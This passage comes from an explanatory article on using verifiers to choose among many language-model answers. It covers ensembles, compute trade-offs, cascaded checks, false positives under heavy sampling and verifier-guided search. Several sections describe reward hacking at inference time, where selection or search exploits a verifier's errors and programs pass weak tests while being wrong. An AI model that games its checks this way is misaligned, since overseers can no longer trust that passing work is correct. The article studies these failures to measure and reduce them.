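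The team used 33 verifiers, mostly with 7 to 72 billion parameters, to choose among 100 answers from Llama 3.3 70B:

| Method | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 78.0% | 42.9% | 82.6% | 69.9% | 68.4% |
| Majority vote | 83.0% | 47.4% | 84.1% | 74.4% | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 94.9% | 90.2% | 87.7% |
| Coverage | 98.6% | 81.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 91.9% |

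Weaver reduced the average selection gap to 4.2 points, from 19.7 with a majority vote. The generator's main advantage was its 100 attempts, since some of the verifiers, such as QwQ-32B, were reasoning models that may well have been better solvers than Llama. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote the answers and the verifiers had at most 8 billion parameters, Weaver averaged 70.0% and a majority vote 57.2%, while coverage was 97.4%.

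The GPQA Diamond result may be too high. *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) ran Weaver on the original data with labels for 5% of the questions. It got the same results on the other three benchmarks, but 64.1% on GPQA Diamond and 66.4% on the full GPQA set. Its coverage and majority-vote figures for full GPQA match those in the GPQA Diamond column above exactly, so that column may mix results from the two sets.

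Weaver also assumes that verifiers make mistakes independently, which is often untrue. Lee, Ma and colleagues propose FUSE, which searches for acceptance thresholds that make the verifiers' agreements fit a weaker form of this assumption. FUSE needs no labels and did about as well as Weaver with the 70-billion-parameter generator.

Neither method helped much with a frontier generator on very hard questions. Combining verifiers can cancel out their separate mistakes, but it can't supply knowledge that all of them lack. Gemini 3 Pro answered 649 questions from Humanity's Last Exam 50 times each, and the team kept only questions with at least one right answer. A random choice was right 52.1% of the time, Weaver 51.2% and FUSE 54.3%, so FUSE closed about 5% of the selection gap. Even the best of the seven verifiers, GPT-5.2, reached only 53.5% on its own.

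Running dozens of verifiers on every answer takes a lot of compute, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model with about 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's final probabilities. On GPQA Diamond, the small model kept 98.2% of Weaver's accuracy and added only 0.57% to the compute used to generate the answers. Total compute per question fell by about 97%, from 35.35 to 1.01 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ calculations). The paper reports a saving of 99.97%, which seems to count only the compute used for checking. The small model was trained on 80% of the benchmark and tested on the remaining 20%, so it might do much worse on other subjects.

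### More samples or more checks?

With a fixed budget, every check means fewer solutions. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, measured this trade-off for generative verifiers of the same size as the generator. If the system writes S solutions and checks each one V times, and a check is λ times as long as a solution, then

cost = S·(1 + λV)

If each check takes twice as much compute as generating a solution (λ = 2) and each solution is checked 32 times (V = 32), generating and checking four solutions takes as much compute as generating 260 without checks. Earlier studies often compared methods with the same number of solutions and ignored the compute used for checking. By that measure, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B verifier looked efficient on MATH, where it matched the accuracy of a majority vote with a quarter as many solutions. When the checks are included,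 the verifier needed eight times as much compute as the vote to reach the same accuracy.

| Generator and problems | Compute needed to match majority vote | Largest reported gain over majority vote | Compute needed for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

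Checking eventually becomes more accurate than voting because voting stops improving, after about 128 solutions for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH. Sampling more solutions then helps only if something other than a vote chooses among them. Checking also helped more on hard problems. On AIME 2024, it nearly doubled Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from voting, but used 256 times as much compute.

For Llama-3.1-8B, Singhi and colleagues estimated the best way to split a compute budget between writing solutions and checking them. As the budget C grows, the best number of solutions rises in proportion to C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution in proportion to C^0.39. With 100 times the budget, a system should write about 14 times as many solutions and run about six times as many checks on each.

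These figures depend on how much compute a check takes and how good the check is. With fine-tuning, the Llama-3.1-8B verifier matched the results it gave without fine-tuning while using up to 16 times less compute. With a score-only verifier, λ is almost zero. On AIME 2025, with about 14 minutes per problem on one graphics processor, Montgomery and colleagues got 15.3% higher accuracy by combining such scores with voting than by using a generative verifier. In software repair, however, Jain and colleagues gained more from writing extra tests than from generating extra patches.

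### When to hand over to an expensive verifier

A system can score every solution with a verifier that takes little compute, then send only the doubtful ones to a stronger verifier or a person. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) works out when a system should use the second check.

Suppose the cheap verifier gives a score w that equals the true probability that the solution is correct. Let an expensive check cost 1, accepting a wrong solution cost a, and rejecting a correct one cost b. The system then has three options:

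- accept, with an expected cost of a·(1 − w)
- reject, with an expected cost of b·w
- hand over, at a cost of 1

The best policy picks the option with the lowest expected loss for each solution, which produces two thresholds. With a = 10 and b = 4, the system should accept solutions scored above 0.9, reject those below 0.25, and hand over the rest.

The initial scores have to be calibrated, meaning that solutions scored 0.95 are correct 95% of the time. If only 70% of them are correct, accepting one has an expected loss of 3 instead of 0.5, and the system should have run the more resource-intensive check.

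A verifier's scores also need to be decisive, a property Kiyani and colleagues call sharpness. If half of all solutions are correct, a verifier that scores every solution 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but the system will send every case for a second check, at a loss of 1 each. If the verifier instead gives half of the solutions 0.98 and the other half 0.02, and is still calibrated, the average loss falls to 0.14. Making scores more decisive without keeping them calibrated is risky, because the system will accept more wrong solutions without a second check.

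Since real scores are rarely calibrated, the team also designed an algorithm that adjusts the thresholds as it runs. The user limits the share of wrong solutions the algorithm may accept, and the share of correct solutions it may reject, without an expensive check. When an expensive check contradicts the cheap verdict, the algorithm moves the relevant threshold. It also sends a random sample of confident cases to the expensive verifier, because errors there would otherwise go undetected. The team proved that both error rates stay close to their limits over a long run, regardless of the problems or the quality of the cheap verifier.

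On small Sudoku puzzles, where the system checked each proposed digit, using the strong verifier every time solved 44.2% of puzzles with 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. With both error limits set to 1%, the algorithm solved 43.1% with 2.87 strong checks, 46% fewer. The weak verifier alone solved 33.6%. On the hardest MATH problems, the weak verifier's scores were less decisive and the reduction was smaller. The algorithm reached 60% accuracy with two strong checks per problem, while using the strong verifier every time reached 63.5% with 2.8.

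The error limits apply to the average over all problems, so a system could stay within them while making most of its mistakes on the hardest ones. The limits also depend on the expensive verifier's verdict being correct. If the expensive verifier is another language model that misses the same errors as the cheap one, passing solutions to it will not catch those errors.

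## Why heavy sampling finds false positives

The accuracy of Cobbe and colleagues' system fell beyond 400 samples per problem, with the same generator and verifier. Extra samples can lower accuracy in different ways, depending on how the system chooses a solution. If it returns the highest-scoring solution, a very rare kind of mistake that the verifier scores highly can account for most of its answers. If it samples until the verifier accepts a solution, most of the extra attempts go to problems the generator can hardly solve, where an accepted solution is most likely to be wrong.

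### Picking the highest score

Suppose 5% of a generator's samples are correct, and the verifier ranks them above almost all the wrong ones. But one sample in 1,000 is a wrong solution that outscores every correct one. Best-of-n then succeeds only if the n samples include a correct solution and none of these high-scoring wrong ones:

accuracy = 0.999ⁿ − 0.949ⁿ

The first term is the chance that no sample is a high-scoring wrong solution. The second term removes the cases where no sample is correct either.

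| Samples | Coverage | Accuracy of best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 40% |
| 77 | 98% | 91% |
| 100 | 99% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 100% | under 0.01% |

Accuracy peaks at 77 samples. An ordinary evaluation could easily miss the fault, because a test set of 500 solutions has a 61% chance of containing no example of it. If the threshold accepted all the correct solutions and only these wrong ones, the verifier would have a true positive rate of 100% and a true negative rate of 99.9%.

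*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that as n grows, the accuracy of best-of-n approaches the share of correct solutions among those with the very highest scores. That share is zero in this example, but it can also be high. When Iyengar used Weaver's combined score to choose among 4 to 64 answers from Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy on MATH-500 was 86–93%, compared with about 81% when language-model judges filtered the answers. On GPQA, the same score gave about 43% accuracy, below the 46–49% from a single judge's verdict.

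### An early law for best-of-n

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall systematically using reward models, which predict which response people prefer. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth and trained smaller ones, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its choices. A small model then picked the best of n responses, and the large one scored the pick.

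The true score R, measured relative to an ordinary response, followed a simple curve:

R = d·(α − β·d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the chosen responses from the generator's usual ones. A larger α means selection helps more at first, and a larger β means the benefit wears off sooner. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). The team chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

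The score declines much more gradually than in the example above, because d grows slowly. Going from 1,000 to 60,000 samples raises d only from 2.4 to 3.2. If the score peaked at 100 samples, 10,000 samples would still keep 74% of the gain, and losing the whole gain would take about 5 million.

Gao and colleagues argue that random noise in the scores cannot explain the decline. With well-behaved noise, a higher-scoring response would still be better on average, though by less than its score suggests. They attribute the decline mainly to unusual responses, where patterns from the reward model's training data no longer hold. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in training, the model may give high scores to answers that are far too long.

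Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but its true score peaked at almost the same d, and the gap between predicted and true scores was about the same. The larger generator therefore did not exploit the reward model's errors more. However, the team compared only two sizes, and neither model could deliberately manipulate its score.

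Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-n to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. They also state a theorem that, as n grows, true quality either keeps moving in one direction or reverses once. This is too general, because quality can reverse more than once. Suppose solutions are correct only if their scores fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles or between the 99.8th and 99.95th. Best-of-n is then right 20% of the time with one sample, 2% with ten, 47% with 1,000 and less than 1% with 10,000. Results with a few samples may therefore be a poor guide to results with many.

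### Sampling until the verifier accepts

Now suppose the system returns the first solution the verifier accepts, and the verifier never rejects a correct solution. Half of the problems are easy for the generator. On these, 80% of samples are correct, 2% are wrong but accepted, and 18% are wrong and rejected. On the other half, only 1% are correct, 5% are wrong but accepted, and 94% are wrong and rejected.

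Iyengar gives a formula for a single problem. Let a be the share of samples that are both correct and accepted, and s the share that are accepted, right or wrong:

chance of solving it within n tries = (a/s)·(1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

The first factor is the verifier's precision on that problem, which does not change with more sampling. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one solution, which approaches 1 as n grows. Accuracy therefore cannot exceed the verifier's precision, which is 0.80/0.82 = 98% for the easy problems and 0.01/0.06 = 17% for the hard ones.

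| Maximum tries | Solved | Wrong answer | No answer | Precision | Solved minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5% | 3.5% | 56.0% | 92% | 37.0 |
| 2 | 48.2% | 6.0% | 45.8% | 89% | 42.1 |
| 5 | 51.0% | 12.3% | 36.7% | 81% | 38.7 |
| 10 | 52.6% | 20.4% | 26.9% | 72% | 32.2 |
| 50 | 56.7% | 41.0% | 2.3% | 58% | 15.7 |
| No limit | 57.1% | 42.9% | 0% | 57% | 14.2 |

Precision falls from 92% to 57% because the mix of remaining problems changes. After two rejections, 96% of them are hard, and on hard problems the verifier accepts five wrong solutions for every correct one. The verifier is no more lenient on hard problems, where it accepts about 5% of wrong solutions, compared with 10% on easy ones.

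If only solved problems count, it is best to keep sampling. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, as in the last column, the best limit is two tries. If it does four times as much harm, the best limit is one, and above about 11.6 times as much, it is better not to use the system at all. Even if computation is free, unlimited sampling is best only when a wrong answer does less than a fifth as much harm as a correct one does good.

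In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in mathematics. They grouped problems by how many attempts it took to get a solution past an automatic check, and had people re-examine a sample of the accepted solutions. The reviewers judged 28% of the solutions wrong when it took two attempts, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight. Two language-model judges marked only 24% and 13% of the last group wrong, so a team relying on such judges would underestimate the error rate.

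A low acceptance rate on a problem can be a sign that many of the accepted solutions are wrong. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct solution and 5% of wrong ones. If half of the samples for a problem pass, about 5% of the accepted ones are wrong, but if only one in 16 passes, the share of accepted samples that are wrong rises to about 79%.

### When the verifier is a set of tests

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested whether weak programming models could match strong ones by sampling until a program passed its tests. The verifier was the fixed set of tests in HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems. They checked the accepted programs for correctness by running them on the larger set of tests in HumanEval+. They drew at least 200 samples per problem from each model, and ran a similar experiment on another benchmark,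 MBPP.

One problem was to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model's program did this but also converted every number to an integer, so 2.5 would become 2. The original tests contained only integers, so the program passed.

Programs that passed the original tests were more likely to be wrong when they came from a weaker model. This held across several model families, mostly on problems with poor tests. By the formula above, a weak model's accuracy with unlimited sampling cannot exceed the precision of its accepted programs. In many cases that limit was below GPT-4o's accuracy with a single attempt, so the weaker model could not have matched GPT-4o with any number of samples.

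The team also gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty of between 0 and 8 for each wrong program that passed. With any penalty above 0, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even when computation was free. At a penalty of 4, it was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models in the comparison, and at high enough penalties it was zero.

Stroebl and colleagues explain this with a model of easy and hard problems like the one above. For Llama 3.1 8B, they classed 58% of the HumanEval problems as easy and the rest as hard. The model solved the easy problems in 87% of samples and the hard ones in 13%. The tests rejected three-quarters of the wrong programs. These figures imply that precision falls from 84% with one attempt to 72% with unlimited attempts.

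Not every model followed this pattern closely. For Code Llama and Cohere's Command models, the frequency of wrong programs rose much more slowly as attempts increased, so the best number of attempts was often much higher. The team could not explain the difference. Some of the "wrong" programs may be defensible, because the problems do not always specify what to do with unusual inputs such as an empty list.

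### Why weak and strong generators both cause trouble

This result does not contradict Zhou and colleagues' finding that verifiers miss more of the errors made by strong generators, because Stroebl and colleagues compared precision, while Zhou and colleagues compared TNR.

Iyengar reanalysed the HumanEval programs from 17 models and found that the tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o. But GPT-4o made so few mistakes that its accepted programs were still more reliable than Vicuna-7B's.

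For example, suppose the weak model gets 10% of its programs right and the strong model 85%. Out of 1,000 programs from each, the tests would wrongly accept about 14 from the weak model and 47 from the strong one. Precision would be 88% for the weak model and 95% for the strong one. (Both papers use the term "false positive rate". Stroebl and colleagues mean the share of accepted programs that are wrong, whereas Iyengar means the share of wrong programs that the tests accept.)

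With verifiers that output a score, setting a separate threshold for each generator may remove some of the difference. Iyengar compared 19 reward models on MATH-500 answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers than of the smaller model's. Setting the threshold so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed reduced that count to nine, about the number expected by chance. The reward models had been giving the larger model's answers higher scores whether they were right or wrong.

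Resetting the threshold requires labelled solutions from the new generator, and a fixed set of tests has no threshold to reset. The comparison also covers only two generators from the same family, so it does not show that a new threshold would be enough for a much stronger generator.

### When repeated voting lowers the ceiling

Checking each solution several times and taking a majority vote might seem to be a safe way to raise precision. Iyengar works out when it has the opposite effect. Let T₁ and F₁ be the shares of correct and wrong solutions that a single check accepts, and Tₖ and Fₖ the shares that a majority of k checks accepts. Voting lowers the ceiling on precision if

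Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁

In other words, voting does harm when it increases the acceptance of wrong solutions by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones.

In Iyengar's example, 40% of solutions are correct. The verifier always accepts 90% of these and always rejects the rest, so voting doesn't affect them. Of the wrong solutions, 60% are convincing and pass a single check 75% of the time, while the other 40% pass only 5% of the time. A single check therefore accepts 47% of the wrong solutions. A majority vote over many checks accepts all the convincing ones and none of the others, which raises the share accepted to 60% and lowers the ceiling from 0.561 to 0.500.

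Voting can help even when it makes wrong solutions more likely to pass. If each check accepts each correct solution with 60% probability, a majority vote over many checks accepts all of them, and the ceiling rises from 0.460 to 0.526.

Both outcomes occur with real judges. Iyengar used verdicts from eight language-model judges on answers from Llama-3.1-70B, choosing a judge at random for each check. On MATH-500, at least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. Using nine checks instead of one lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems but left the average almost unchanged, at about 0.72.

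On GPQA, judges using nine checks accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones. With 64 answers per question, this added 4.8 percentage points to accuracy. A team can test whether repeated checks help its own judges by having them check a sample of labelled solutions several times each.

### Stricter acceptance, abstaining and stopping early

A stricter threshold does less harm when a system makes many attempts, because if it rejects one correct solution, there may be others. Iyengar tested this on software repairs from R2E-Gym's 32-billion-parameter agent. With a single attempt per issue, rejecting every patch that scored below 0.5 reduced the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%. A method that chose the threshold from labelled examples used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two attempts and a stricter one for four or more.

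A stricter threshold does nothing about wrong solutions that outscore every correct one. Raising it would remove the correct solutions first.

Abstaining works well when hard problems are the main source of error. In the example with easy and hard problems, the system could draw 20 samples and return an accepted one only if the verifier accepts at least ten. Nearly all the easy problems would meet this condition, but almost none of the hard ones would. The system would solve 48.8% of the problems, give a wrong answer to 1.2% and abstain on the rest. Stopping after two tries uses far fewer samples and solves about as many problems, but it gets 6.0% wrong.

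The drawback is that the system gives up on hard problems it could have solved. In the example, these make up about 8% of all problems. Sampling may also be most valuable for these problems, since a single attempt hardly ever solves them.

Stopping at the first accepted solution also saves computation. If the system would otherwise choose at random among accepted solutions, further samples cannot make its answer more reliable. Iyengar simulated early stopping on competitive programming problems, with the public tests as the verifier. Using the saved attempts on unsolved problems increased accuracy by an average of 0.56 points.

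### Adding a different verifier

A second verifier helps if it catches mistakes that the first one misses. Suppose it accepts every correct solution and rejects 90% of the wrong ones that the first verifier accepts. In the example with easy and hard problems, precision with unlimited sampling would then rise from 57% to 83%.

In the best-of-n example, the same second verifier would reduce high-scoring wrong solutions from one in 1,000 samples to one in 10,000. Accuracy with 1,000 samples would rise from 37% to 90%, but it would fall back to 37% with 10,000 samples, so the second verifier only delays the decline.

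Language models often make the same errors, so a different kind of check may be more useful than another model. Jain and colleagues, for example, combined reading with tests. Stroebl and colleagues found that wrong programs that passed the original tests broke instructions about naming, comments and line length more often than correct programs did. A simple style check might therefore help to separate them, though the team did not try this.

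### Limiting how far selection follows the score

Another approach is to use the score less aggressively. Soft best-of-n picks a solution at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely:

chance of picking solution i = exp(λ·scoreᵢ) / Σ exp(λ·scoreⱼ)

When λ is zero, every solution is equally likely to be chosen, and as λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues tested it on responses where the score was misleading only for the top 5%. With the best λ, true quality was about 10% higher than with best-of-n once there were around 50 samples. They found this λ using the true scores, so in practice the method needs some reliable labels. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports only modest benefits for models that control robots, and no single setting worked best throughout.

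Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead lower the scores of unusual solutions. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses from the generator. The network predicts poorly when a response is unusual, so they subtract its error from the score:

adjusted score = score − λ·(prediction error)

One test used solutions from Llama-3.2-3B, with up to 512 samples per problem. On GSM8K, accuracy with the plain score peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. With the adjusted score, it peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at 512.

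However, choosing the response with the smallest prediction error alone gave 80.3%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, accuracy at 512 samples was 1.7% with the score alone, 11.0% with both and 22.1% with the prediction error alone. Much of the improvement therefore came from relying less on a poor reward model, and a better reward model might benefit less.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that ordinary best-of-n can get worse when n is large. It proposes a rule that limits how much selection can increase the chance of any particular solution, and proves that quality under this rule never drops below a fixed level, however many samples the system draws. When Phi-3-Mini generated 8,192 samples per GSM8K problem, selecting with the weakest of four reward models lowered accuracy by 5.6% under best-of-n and raised it by 0.9% under the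 new rule. With the strongest reward model, accuracy rose by 13.1% under best-of-n and 12.4% under the new rule, a difference within the margin of error.

With a limit of 20, selection could make a solution at most 20 times as likely as it was in ordinary sampling. In the best-of-n example, the system would return a high-scoring wrong solution at most 2% of the time, and could still return correct solutions, which make up 5% of samples, up to 98% of the time. But the limit restricts rare correct solutions just as much. In Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi's competition problem, best-of-n found the only correct solution among 200. With a limit of 20, the system would return a solution that rare at most 10% of the time.

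## Searching with a verifier as guide

In best-of-n, the verifier scores solutions only after the generator has finished them. If a solution goes wrong at its second step, the generator still writes all the remaining steps. A verifier that can score unfinished solutions lets the system drop bad starts early and use its computation on better ones.

A score for an unfinished solution can measure either whether the steps so far are correct or how likely they are to lead to the right answer. In the Game of 24, for example, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic, using each once, to make 24. Starting from 1, 2, 3 and 4, the step 4 − 3 = 1 is correct, but it leaves 1, 1 and 2, which cannot make 24. The step 1 + 2 = 3 leaves 3, 3 and 4, and (3 + 3) × 4 = 24. A verifier that only checks for mistakes would rate the two steps equally.

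### How process verifiers get their labels

The most direct method is to pay people to mark each step. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a team at OpenAI had people label steps as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first wrong step. A neutral step might be valid but misleading. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The team mostly chose wrong solutions that its current verifier rated highly, because these contained at least one error the verifier had missed. In a simulation where a large verifier replaced the human labellers, this selection method made the data about 2.6 times as efficient.

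The verifier estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. Multiplying puts long solutions at a disadvantage. For example, twenty steps with a probability of 0.98 each give a score of only 0.67. Other systems instead use the lowest step score or the score at the last step.

When choosing among up to 1,860 solutions per problem, the process verifier picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. Its lead over an outcome verifier grew with the number of solutions. The generator and both verifiers were based on GPT-4, so the generator's advantage came from making many attempts. The two verifiers had different training data, but smaller verifiers trained on identical solutions also did better with process labels.

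*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaces the human labellers with sampling. From each step, a model completes the solution eight times, and an answer matcher checks the results. The step's "hard" label is 1 if any completion reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise, while its "soft" label is the fraction of completions that reach the right answer. If two of the eight completions are right, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.25.

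Hard labels can be wrong in both directions. If a sound step leads to the right answer in only 10% of completions, because the rest of the problem is difficult, all eight completions will fail 43% of the time and the step will get a 0. If completions recover from a faulty step 5% of the time, that step will get a 1 about 34% of the time.

The verifiers trained on hard labels were still useful. One with 34 billion parameters chose among 256 solutions per MATH problem from a 67-billion-parameter generator. Its choices were correct on 47.0% of problems, compared with 45.3% for an outcome verifier and 45.4% for a majority vote. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues avoid both human labelling and sampled completions by taking step labels from Lean.

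### Outcome verifiers as forecasts

An outcome verifier can also score unfinished solutions, even though its labels describe only final answers. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) proved in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* that the best score for an unfinished solution under the training objective is the share of training solutions with the same opening that end with the right answer. The score therefore estimates how likely the solution is to end correctly. In practice, most long openings appear only once in the training data, so the verifier has to generalise from similar ones.

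In the Game of 24, a 7-billion-parameter generator guided by a verifier of this kind solved 78.7% of puzzles while considering 20 candidates per step. A majority vote over 100 attempts solved 11.7%. Majority voting is a weak baseline here, because checking the arithmetic is enough to identify any correct attempt among the 100.

Yu, Gao and Wang argue that outcome labels suit search better than step labels because they train a verifier to predict whether a partial solution will eventually succeed. But Math-Shepherd's step labels also estimate eventual success, so a process verifier trained on them makes a similar prediction. Both kinds of prediction depend on the model that wrote the solutions or completions. A stronger generator may succeed from a partial solution that a weaker one nearly always fails to finish, so the scores can become too low as generators improve.

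### Beam search

Beam search is a simple way to use these scores. It has two settings: K, the number of candidates at each step, and b, the number kept.

1. Sample K possible first steps.
2. Score each one with the verifier.
3. Keep the b highest-scoring candidates and drop the rest.
4. Sample K/b next steps from each survivor, which gives K longer candidates.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the solutions are finished, then choose one by its score or by a vote.

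The tree below shows a search on the earlier puzzle with K = 4 and b = 2. The scores are made up.

```
Start: 1, 2, 3, 4
├─ 1 + 2 = 3   leaves 3, 3, 4    0.70   keep
│  ├─ 3 + 3 = 6   leaves 4, 6    0.90   keep
│  │  ├─ 4 × 6 = 24              0.99   return
│  │  └─ 4 + 6 = 10              0.01
│  └─ 3 × 3 = 9   leaves 4, 9    0.30   drop
├─ 2 − 1 = 1   leaves 1, 3, 4    0.50   keep
│  ├─ 1 + 3 = 4   leaves 4, 4    0.40   keep
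│  │  ├─ 4 × 4 = 16              0.02
│  │  └─ 4 + 4 = 8               0.01
│  └─ 3 × 4 = 12  leaves 1, 12   0.20   drop
├─ 4 − 3 = 1   leaves 1, 1, 2    0.45   drop
└─ 3 × 4 = 12  leaves 1, 2, 12   0.40   drop
```

The search succeeds even though the verifier makes a mistake in the first round. It drops 3 × 4 = 12, which could have led to 1 × 2 × 12 = 24, and keeps 2 − 1 = 1, which is a dead end. If it had also scored 1 + 2 = 3 at only 0.35, both steps it kept would have been dead ends, and the search would have failed even with accurate scores in later rounds.

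### Comparisons with independent sampling

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared beam search with best-of-n on 500 MATH problems, with budgets of up to 256 solutions. A beam search with K candidates per step generates about as much text as K full solutions, so the budgets were roughly equal. Both methods chose the final answer by a weighted vote. The generator and verifier were both PaLM 2 models, so the generator's only advantage was the number of attempts it made.

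Beam search clearly beat best-of-n at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often ended up behind. Lookahead search writes a few more steps after each candidate before scoring it. At equal budgets it generally did worse than the other methods, even though the extra steps should make the scores more accurate.

The results depended on difficulty, which the team measured by the generator's own success rate. On the easiest two of five levels, larger budgets reduced the accuracy of beam search but not of best-of-n. Beam search was consistently better than best-of-n on the third and fourth levels, and neither method made much progress on the hardest. Choosing the method by difficulty nearly matched best-of-n while using a quarter of the computation, not counting the 2,048 samples per problem used to estimate difficulty.

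Snell and colleagues attribute the decline to search exploiting the verifier's errors. Some solutions found by search ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others had only one or two steps. A process verifier trained on PRM800K was easy to exploit even with best-of-n, probably because its training solutions came from GPT-4 rather than PaLM 2.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with independent sampling on coverage rather than final accuracy, at equal numbers of finished solutions. They used two 7-billion-parameter generators and verifiers built from the same models. The table shows beam search's coverage minus that of independent sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath 7B with an outcome verifier.

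| MATH level | One finished solution | 32 finished solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 |
| 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
| 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 |
| 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| 5, after training only on levels 1–4 | +1.2 | −32.8 |

The search generated eight candidates for every one it kept, so it used several times as much computation as independent sampling. The extra computation exaggerates its advantage with one finished solution and makes its losses with 32 solutions more striking. Process verifiers lost even more coverage at every level, possibly because their training labels from Math-Shepherd were noisy.

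The two studies' apparent disagreement about hard problems may be partly due to their different measures. Snell and colleagues, who found search more helpful on fairly hard problems, measured final accuracy. The other study measured coverage, which counts a correct solution even if no verifier could pick it out. A verifier that drops good partial solutions may also overlook good finished ones, so independent sampling could have higher coverage without giving more correct final answers.

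### Why search loses good solutions

A simple calculation shows how search can start ahead and fall behind later. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the generator gets each one right 70% of the time, so a single attempt succeeds 2.8% of the time. Suppose also that at least one correct partial solution survives each round of beam search with 95% probability, and that adding candidates doesn't change this probability because the verifier keeps making the same mistakes.

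| Budget, in full solutions | Coverage with independent sampling | Coverage with search |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 37% | 60% |
| 32 | 60% | 60% |
| 100 | 94% | 60% |

Search succeeds in about 60% of cases (0.95¹⁰) at every budget. Independent sampling overtakes it at about 32 solutions because an error in one attempt does not affect the others.

Yu, Li and Wang found that 77% to 89% of failed searches had produced valid candidates at some step and then dropped them all in this way. They counted a partial solution as valid if at least one of several completions reached the right answer, so some valid candidates may have been unsound starts followed by a lucky completion. The errors were most common when few of the candidates were valid, which is when good guidance matters most. Generating more candidates per step did little to help and sometimes lowered coverage.

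One remedy is to choose survivors at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to survive. On level 5 problems that were harder than the training problems, the share of rounds with a surviving valid candidate rose by up to 11.2 percentage points. On GSM8K, where the verifier was more reliable, the gain was at most two points. The team did not test whether the final solutions also improved.

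In *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models* (2025), the same team later trained a verifier that also estimates how uncertain each score is. The search uses a form of Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible score for each candidate from its range of uncertainty and keeps the candidates with the highest draws, so a candidate with a low but uncertain score sometimes survives. With 16 samples per problem on GSM8K, coverage was 90.5%, compared with 85.8% for ordinary search.

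*Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026) estimates uncertainty by scoring the same candidate several times with different parts of the verifier switched off. If the scores vary widely, the candidate is probably unlike the training data. A separate controller then determines where to use more computation.

In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) compared several search and sampling methods on eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters and found that none was always best. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that the best choice depends on the generator, the process verifier and the difficulty of the problem. With a suitable method, a generator with 1 billion parameters did better on MATH-500 than a model with 405 billion, although the smaller figure doesn't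 include the process verifier's parameters.

### Searching over complete proofs

Two recent systems for competition proofs search over finished attempts instead of single steps. The verifier lists the faults in a whole proof, and the generator uses the list to write a better version. The system can therefore repair a low-scoring proof instead of abandoning it. In both systems, the same model, trained by reinforcement learning on both tasks, writes and checks the proofs, so the generator's advantage is the number of attempts it makes.

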